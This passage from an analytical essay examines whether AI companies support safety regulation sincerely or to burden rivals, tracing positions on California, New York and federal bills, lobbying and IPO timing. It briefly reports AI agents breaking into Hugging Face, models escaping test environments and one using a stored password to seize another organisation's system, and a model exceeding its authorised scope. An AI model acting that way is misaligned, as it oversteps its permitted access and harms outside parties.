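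| Date | Rule or proposal | Supported | Opposed, or asked for something weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU AI Act: "high-risk" duties for all general-purpose models | | OpenAI |
| May–June 2023 | A US agency to license the most capable models | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google |
| August 2024 | California SB 1047: safety duties, audits, liability | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz |
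| June 2025 | Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| June 2025 | New York's RAISE bill, as first passed | | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| July–August 2025 | EU code of practice | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft; xAI, safety chapter only | Meta |
| September 2025 | California SB 53, before passage | Anthropic; Meta, in part | OpenAI |
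| December 2025 | One federal standard in place of state laws | Nvidia, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | |
| By July 2026 | Illinois SB 315: yearly outside audits | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| June 2026 | Federal power to block dangerous models | Anthropic | |
| July 2026 | Early restrictions on open-weight models | | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
| August 2026 | Stricter duties under SB 53 | OpenAI | |
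| August–September 2026 | Massachusetts bill: outside evaluation every four months | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules for frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic | |

### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing powerful models in 2023. Microsoft, its main investor, endorsed the idea the same month Altman proposed it to the Senate. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI regulation to existing agencies, with guidance from a federal standards institute. So the largest companies disagreed about licensing, the proposal that best fits the critics' charge that they back regulation to raise rivals' costs.

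In Europe, OpenAI asked for less regulation. In June 2023 Time magazine published a paper that the company had sent to EU officials the previous September, while they were drafting the AI Act. Some drafts proposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, which would have required testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people might put it to high-risk uses. The European Parliament's June 2023 version left out the default.

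These requests do not flatly contradict each other, since Altman wanted licences for models more capable than GPT-3. But the European duties would have applied to every developer of a general-purpose model, so a company that wanted to burden small rivals had reason to welcome them. OpenAI instead tried to avoid the cost of complying. Later that year Mistral, then less than a year old, lobbied against the Act's rules for such models, as Salop and Scheffman would expect of an entrant, and the French government supported its position.

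### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have cost developers more than any other American bill of its time, and it needed only the governor's signature to become law.

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations chair on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong, and to a new agency that would help set the standards. It proposed that any developer that spent more than $100 million training a model should have to publish a safety plan and be honest about whether it was following it, but could decide what the plan contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

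Most of Anthropic's requests would have reduced its own costs. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and narrower protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted the state to have the power to raise the bill's thresholds so that fewer models came under it, which a company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to request. Its request to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models fits the critics' view better, because smaller firms that buy both might have valued that section.

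Legislators accepted many of the changes and dropped the agency. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and stopped short of asking him to sign. It thought the burden was feasible "for companies like ours" and expected the thresholds to largely exempt smaller ones.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day. It argued that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI said it supported three bills in Congress that would have backed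 a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None of them would have required developers to test their models. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had called for federal licensing, which the California bill did not include.

Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters too, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported. Meta, which was publishing its models' weights, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). It also objected that developers could be held responsible for what other people did with their technology, Government Technology reported. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), none of which was competing to build frontier models, wrote to Wiener with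 similar worries about open-source developers.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) openly argued that the bill would raise rivals' costs. It wrote that start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, so the threshold would not protect them. It added that large companies had "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to pay outside counsel, which would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". But the firm also wrote that nearly every major developer and investor had objected to the bill. If the bill would benefit the big technology companies, they either did not realize it or expected the bill to cost them more than they would gain. The firm's letter predates the August amendments, which removed some of the provisions it disliked most.

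Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, although it would have applied to xAI. Imbue, a small developer that thought its future models might be covered, also supported the bill and wrote that companies could adopt robust safety practices "while remaining competitive". The bill's supporters published Imbue's endorsement on their campaign site, *Support for SB 1047*, and other small developers may have disagreed.

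Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His objection, almost the opposite of the critics', was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the first RAISE bill

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less, and legislators cut it further before the final vote. They dropped audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change who was covered. They also let companies keep their assessments of internally used models out of public view. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded these changes as concessions to the bill's opponents.

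Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the bill was amended. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that the amendments narrowed the bill to large AI programs. Anthropic (2025) said the bill's duties "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The bill included much of what Anthropic had sought in 2024, including a 15-day deadline for incident reports and whistleblower rules that left out contractors. But it lacked the liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal.

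CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents. In August, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) had proposed to Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had said it would sign the code and was already working with the agency, so complying with state law would have cost it almost nothing. Meta had refused to sign the code a month earlier, citing legal uncertainty, and would have needed a federal agreement to qualify. The proposal could therefore have cost Meta more than it cost OpenAI, though OpenAI probably cared more about its own saving. Lehane also asked Newsom to exempt small developers.

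After SB 53 became law, OpenAI said it could "live with it", The Decoder reported. Meta was more favorable, with a spokesman saying the company wanted regulation that balanced safeguards with innovation and calling SB 53 "a step in that direction", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

Anthropic's record in New York is more mixed. After the legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised it on X. He said that some definitions were too vague, that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and that it was unclear whether companies could correct a mistake before being penalised. He also warned that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies".

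Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the bill, called parts of this misleading. He replied that the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, and that "an army of lobbyists" was already portraying it as a burden on start-ups. He added that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, that financial firms already report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and that a right to correct mistakes would leave the law nearly toothless.

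Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. Clark's objection to RAISE was the one Sacks would make against Anthropic four months later, and the same exemption answers both. The final version of RAISE kept the 72-hour deadline and lowered the fines, and Anthropic supported it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.

### Who should make the rules?

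Many of the companies prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, and some would accept a ban on state laws before a federal law exists. In 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to do the same. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to override state AI laws through defence legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

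The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that large companies back regulation to raise their rivals' costs. Complying with many different state laws is a fixed cost that large legal departments absorb easily, so companies that wanted to burden start-ups should have favored those laws. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, and Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for start-ups, has long argued for a federal standard. However, the state laws on frontier AI mostly exempt small firms, so preempting them would mainly relieve the large ones.

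By mid-2026 OpenAI had stopped opposing state regulation and begun trying to shape it. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws and called the process "reverse federalism", since the states were building a national standard from the bottom up. Lehane wanted other states to follow their example and leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described this approach as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's regular critics, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the audits in Illinois.

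Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and that it should leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. This condition would protect the public from a weak federal law. It would also favor Anthropic's preferred rules, because any weaker bill would leave state laws in place.

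### Asking for more in 2026

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asked for much of what it had resisted two years earlier. It wanted the federal government to be able to block a dangerous model before any harm occurred, and to fine developers in proportion to their worldwide revenue, with larger fines for repeat violations. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have burdened companies and missed the danger, but that now "the risks are clearly here". He had already said in his August 2024 letter to Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

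Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so this proposal is weaker evidence than support for a bill close to a vote. When Amodei published his five principles in November, they met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's (2026) National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

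OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed the year before. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could create a moat around OpenAI, but that the protections might also be necessary. In 2025 OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

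On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national regulation. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company wanted the rules to depend on what models can do rather than on company size, and to cover only the few companies building the most powerful models. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that the requirements would include checks a model must pass before release. OpenAI was again asking for something close to the tests Altman had called for in 2023.

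OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Newsom signed two of them, on outside evaluators and auditors, the same day, so OpenAI's support cannot have done much to get them passed.

The Massachusetts bill is a better test because it was still being negotiated when the companies took sides. PYMNTS reported in September that Anthropic supported requiring an independent evaluation every four months, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. In August, OpenAI had written to lawmakers suggesting a yearly audit like the one in Illinois and warning against "fragmented oversight". It made this request for a more lenient bill in the same month that it asked another state to make its law stricter.

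### Political money

The largest sums have gone to opponents of state regulation. Leading the Future, a group that can spend without limit on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own groups.

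Anthropic is the main spender on the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei has also promised "substantial financial backing" for his June proposals.

OpenAI did not contribute to Leading the Future, but Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. A group he funded was therefore opposing the sponsor of a frontier safety law less than a year before his company called for such laws to be mandatory. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because an executive may hold different views from his employer, and Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework. But OpenAI's official statements alone give a misleading picture of its influence.

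Disclosed lobbying is smaller and harder to interpret. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's figure covers issues from privacy to taxes, and the disclosures do not show how much was spent on each.

### In public and behind closed doors

Most of the letters quoted here come from legislative files or the companies' own websites, so their candour lies somewhere between that of a press release and a private conversation. Where both a company's public and private positions have come to light, the private one has sometimes been less favourable to regulation. OpenAI's requests in Brussels became public only because Time obtained documents from the European Commission. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that in the past it "did not endorse" some of the four California bills, while NDTV reported that it had lobbied against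 some of them.

OpenAI's public and private positions matched in at least one case. On the day it called publicly for national rules, it emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But OpenAI probably expected a reporter to see an email sent to many offices, so it may not show what the company says in private.

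Trade associations make it harder to tell what companies lobby for in private. Meta spoke favorably of SB 53 and Google took no prominent public stand on it, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both belong, opposed it unless amended. Because the association represents many members, outsiders can't tell how hard either company pushed for that position.

Researchers have rarely compared companies' public and private positions systematically. The closest attempt is a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, in which Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen described companies shaping the agenda and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts mostly feared that this influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They worried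 less about strict rules that shut out competitors, the danger Sacks and Andreessen emphasise. The study relies on what well-informed people believe, not on records of what lobbyists said, and many of the experts may have wanted more regulation.

### Do the positions fit the theory?

Four of the six large developers in the table opposed SB 1047, although it was the best chance for the incumbents as a group to burden smaller rivals, if they had wanted to. The critics can answer, following Salop and Scheffman, that the bill's liability could have cost a large developer more than the developer would have gained from its rivals' difficulties.

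If support is taken as proof that a rule is profitable, and opposition as proof only that it is too expensive, no position a company takes could count against the claim that it backs safety regulation to raise its rivals' costs. The theory is more useful if it can predict which companies will support which rules.

Oster emphasised differences between parts of an industry, and these explain some of the companies' positions well. Meta was publishing its weights when it opposed SB 1047, and Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have defended the open models and start-ups from which they profit. Such differences don't explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic diverged in 2024 and 2025. All three mainly sold access to closed models and had published safety frameworks like those the bills required. The bills would have cost them similar amounts, yet only Anthropic came round to SB 1047 or endorsed SB 53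 before it passed. One commercial explanation is that Anthropic's business customers pay partly for its reputation for safety, so a disclosure law would advertise what it already did. Anthropic would then gain from higher demand rather than from raising its rivals' costs.

Until 2025, Anthropic's support grew as the rules became cheaper for it. It withheld support from the original SB 1047, leaned towards supporting the amended version, and endorsed SB 53 only after legislators had removed the audits. In 2026 the pattern reversed, as Anthropic backed the costliest state bill and proposed something even costlier.

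OpenAI opposed the 2025 law, which was cheap to comply with, but wanted a more expensive one in 2026, perhaps partly because it had already paid for much of what it was asking for. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a law requiring rivals to monitor their models would have cost it relatively little extra. The textile mills were in a similar position once they had complied with the cotton dust rule. But OpenAI installed the safeguards because its agents had broken into another company, and that break-in would also have persuaded a sincere company that the law was too weak.

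Cost does not explain OpenAI's position in Massachusetts. If an evaluation costs $1 million, as in the earlier example, requiring three a year instead of one would add $2 million a year, which is trivial for OpenAI. The company may have feared that every state would add its own evaluation schedule, or that frequent evaluations would slow its releases.

A company's support for rules that carry real penalties for itself is better evidence of its motives than support for disclosure rules. Anthropic has supported liability for catastrophes since 2024. OpenAI has been more cautious. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for some disasters, and that Anthropic opposed it.

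Revenue-based fines support the same conclusion. A maximum fine of 1 per cent of annual revenue would have exposed Anthropic to a fine of up to $650 million at its August 2026 revenue rate, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. A company trying to exclude small rivals should prefer a flat fine, which takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.

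## Are the companies' motives strategic or sincere?

Outsiders can learn almost nothing about a company's motives from its public calls for regulation, because a company that fears AI's risks and one that wants to raise its rivals' costs would both ask for rules that bind everyone. Only behaviour that is more likely under one motive than the other can help distinguish them.

Probability theory gives a simple way to measure how much a company's actions help an outsider judge its motives. Suppose he starts out thinking that fear and scheming are equally likely. If 80 per cent of both frightened and scheming companies would endorse safety testing, an endorsement doesn't change his view. If 30 per cent of frightened companies would delay a valuable product for safety's sake, and 10 per cent of scheming ones would do so for show, a delay makes the odds three to one in favour of fear. These percentages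 are illustrative, since nobody has real ones. The method also requires counting each fact once. Anthropic told investors about a delay to its next model in October 2026 and told the public about the same delay in November, so the two announcements count as one piece of evidence.

| Evidence | If the company wants to burden rivals | If it fears the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Views before it had anything to sell | Little sign of concern | The same concern |
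| Timing of warnings | Close to fundraising, or when it is ahead | After new evidence of danger |
| Statements to investors | Rules would be good for business | The danger, described as it is in public |
| Choice of harms | Those whose remedies hurt rivals more | Those it thinks worst, whoever pays |
| Voluntary promises | Dropped once they cost something | Kept at some cost |
| Sacrifices made alone | None, or cheap ones | Some that reduce its sales or its lead |

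A company might also talk about danger to sell shares, avoid lawsuits or make its product sound powerful. None of these aims requires a law that hurts a competitor, and some of what critics cite as proof of regulatory capture is better evidence of these aims than of capture.

### What the founders believed early on

Dario Amodei joined the AI field in 2014. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he was working on its dangers by 2016, and links to a paper he co-wrote that year on how learning systems can cause accidents. Anthropic was founded five years later, in 2021.

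Critics trace the warnings to 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect at the time, though the following month it created a for-profit arm to raise money.

Anthropic's founders also made a sacrifice. They said they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, and they were handing control of its board to outside experts with a limited financial stake, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023. That sacrifice now looks smaller. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the prospectus published before the company's listing shows that the founders together hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. With the employees'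 support, they can overrule the trust that chooses most of the directors. Founders with that much control could decide whether to slow the company down against its shareholders' wishes.

Some employees have acted on their fears at their own expense. In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that one of the company's safety leads had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. Resigning does not raise a competitor's costs, so that motive cannot explain Coxon's decision. But he wanted a pause and Anthropic did not, so his sincerity alone does not show that the people who write its policy proposals are sincere.

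After Sacks made his accusation in 2025, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it". That was a technology reporter's impression, but the early record supports it. It is very unlikely that Anthropic's founders invented their fear to lobby. But their beliefs in 2016 are much weaker evidence of why they would prefer one bill to another in 2026, when investors valued their company at more than $1 trillion.

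### Warnings and share sales

The timing of Anthropic's statements on AI risk looks bad for the company because they came around its stock-market listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to list. Three days later Clark co-wrote an essay on AI that builds its own successors, and on 10 June Amodei called for mandatory testing. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September, and the company published its prospectus on 26 October. His second essay followed on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. The listing raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

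Coincidences of this sort are easy to find, though. If a company has twelve product launches, filings or funding rounds a year, evenly spread, a warning issued on a random date will fall within ten days of one of them about 69 per cent of the time. The listing also took a long time to prepare. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported in December that the company had hired a law firm to prepare for it, so anything Amodei said in the following year came shortly before or after a share sale.

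Faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face prompted Amodei's September essay. Both worries were recent, as we would expect if he were sincere. He also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. A sceptic could point out that a pause in 2023 would have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI, whereas by 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders.

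Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the warnings are meant for investors. He told the Associated Press that the companies were presenting themselves as the safest bet so that money and computing power would flow to them and not to smaller competitors (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). If he is right, the warnings harm rivals without any legislation. A company with that aim would have little need for a law that slowed its own research, and asking for one could make it harder to sell shares on the promise of growth.

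The theory that companies time these appeals to impress investors fits OpenAI less well. It made much the same appeals in September, but Altman had called going public this year "ill-advised" and planned to wait until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI still needs private investors, so timing could matter to it too. Overall, the timing is weak evidence that the companies want to impress investors and weaker evidence that they want to raise rivals' costs.

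### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so companies write prospectuses more carefully than essays. In Anthropic's, 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Lawyers include every risk they can think of because an omission might lead to a lawsuit.

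Anthropic warned that an accident at any frontier laboratory could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. This warning does not rule out that the company expects to profit from regulation, because a company that hoped for one kind of law and feared another would have included the same sentence.

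Anthropic has warned that its safety measures could slow its progress against competitors without them. A law that imposed the measures on everyone would remove that handicap and cost Anthropic little, because it already pays for them. The company therefore has a commercial reason to want such a law. It would have the same reason if its concern for safety were sincere, since losing customers to a less careful developer would not make anyone safer.

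Thezvi, who wants much stricter limits on AI than Anthropic does, found the prospectus less frank than Amodei's essays. He thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and treated limits on the pace of development as applying either to the whole industry or to no one. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In September, Amodei had written that companies should pursue AI that improves AI very carefully, if at all.

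A company that privately expected the technology to be harmless would have reason to ask Congress to slow the central part of its own plan only if it expected the law to slow its competitors more. But the sequence also shows how much Anthropic thinks it has at stake. An investor who believed the prospectus would expect the company to accept a limit on its pace only if its competitors had one too.

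Anthropic also warned in its filing that its views on safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble over employees' visas, according to a Politico report summarised in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Most companies avoid such risks by keeping quiet. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some offensive military uses of its models. That dispute was about weapons, not regulation, and a reputation for principle may win customers elsewhere. Still, antagonising the government is a risky way to burden a start-up, and this is the strongest evidence of sincerity in the filing.

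### Harms the companies discuss less

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, accuses the companies of emphasising dangers that suit them. She told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present risks, such as the use of AI in warfare. The Los Angeles Times article also lists surveillance, uncontrolled hacking and the environmental effects of data centres as neglected subjects.

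Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", and that minors may be at particular risk. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* sets this beside the company's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. Amodei's proposals for federal law focus on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Anthropic's framework leaves child safety to the states.

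Rules about children and mental health would apply to products that the leading companies already sell to millions of people, and few start-ups have as many users. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would therefore prefer to talk about other risks. But someone who thought that AI might kill everyone would also talk mostly about that, so a focus on extinction is weaker evidence about the companies' motives than Shoker suggests.

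Anthropic has also publicly raised some issues that could cost it money. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025)). In June 2026 Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts for citizens and a larger social safety net, Axios reported. These programs would need funding, and AI companies would be an obvious source. But the job-loss prediction also promotes Anthropic's product by emphasizing what it can do.

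Conrad Stosz used to run the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that companies submit voluntarily. In September he observed that the companies were offering to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. This is a better argument than the one about neglected harms, because a company that feared AI's dangers ought to want the most independent examiner available. Amodei partly answered it in November, when he asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

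### Promises withdrawn and a draft bill

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets numbered levels of safeguards according to a model's abilities. The company promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the promised definition was incomplete. Anthropic had defined the dangerous abilities that would trigger the fourth level, but not the detailed tests meant to give early warning of them. The company called the 2023 version of the policy outdated and said that it had published the changes.

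The larger retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

If a company's motives are strategic, it will abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is roughly what happened. But the change is also consistent with sincere motives. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, it would lose its place and the danger would remain, as in the two-firm race described earlier. A sincere company in that position would admit that it was weakening the promise and then seek a law to replace it. Anthropic asked for such a law four months later. The episode shows that there is a limit to how much the company will sacrifice alone, and that outsiders shouldn't treat its voluntary policies as permanent.

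A leaked draft bill bears more directly on whether Anthropic wants to exclude competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the draft to congressional staff. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including, critics said, parts of SB 53. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state law. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

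A company trying to keep rivals out would want a rule that often blocks them. The rule in this draft would hardly ever have blocked anyone, including Anthropic. The draft fits a company that wanted mild, uniform obligations, which is closer to ordinary regulatory capture, or one that wanted something a hostile White House might sign. Either way, Anthropic was asking for less in private than in public.

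### Delays that cost money

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model in November 2026, but postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that he would extend the delay if the company's work on security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) was not good enough by then. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Together, these staff make up around 3 per cent of its workforce of about 5,300.

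If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost it about $750 million in sales at the August rate. It could easily afford that, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The loss could be larger, because more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

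There are several simpler explanations for the delay. In October, Anthropic told investors that it was meant to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Any company would want to protect something so valuable. In November, Amodei added another reason, improving the model's alignment, which is harder to explain as a company protecting its property.

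The delay could also have been a response to failures. The company disclosed in its prospectus that four models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One had found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay. Even so, the company had ordinary reasons to be careful after making these disclosures, including fear of lawsuits.

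Publicity is another possible motive. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that new models went on sale shortly before the listing. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, though index funds were also buying them that day. The blog's writer still believes that something really was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

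A delay that nobody else has to match raises only Anthropic's costs. It could benefit the company if Congress then imposed something similar on its competitors, but in November 2026 such a law was unlikely to pass soon. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a Columbia professor, who expected President Trump to veto anything the new Democratic Congress passed.

The delay is therefore moderate evidence of sincerity, and the security motive takes away some of its force.

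Anthropic probably gave up more earlier, when it kept Mythos, a model it called too dangerous for the public, from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". At the time, the company was not proposing that the law make others do the same. But holding the model back also protected Anthropic from blame for attacks customers might have carried out with it, and restricted access can add to a product's prestige.

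OpenAI has also withheld a model. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that cared only about profit would have done the same, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions, and they would have had a strong legal case if it harmed them. The decision is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, but it does suggest that the danger is real, because the company found the fault in a product it wanted to sell.

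Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. He writes that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

### One company in both roles

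An AI company can have both the bootleggers' financial motive and the Baptists' moral one, though in Yandle's story these belong to different people. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety, because businesses want models they can control and understand. If so, the company earns money from the same quality it asks the law to require.

Amodei's account of his strategy closely ties Anthropic's commercial success to safety. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and the rest of the industry copies it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that the method works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole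 field. On this view, almost anything that helps Anthropic win also serves safety, so someone who sincerely holds it will rarely have to choose between his principles and his income.

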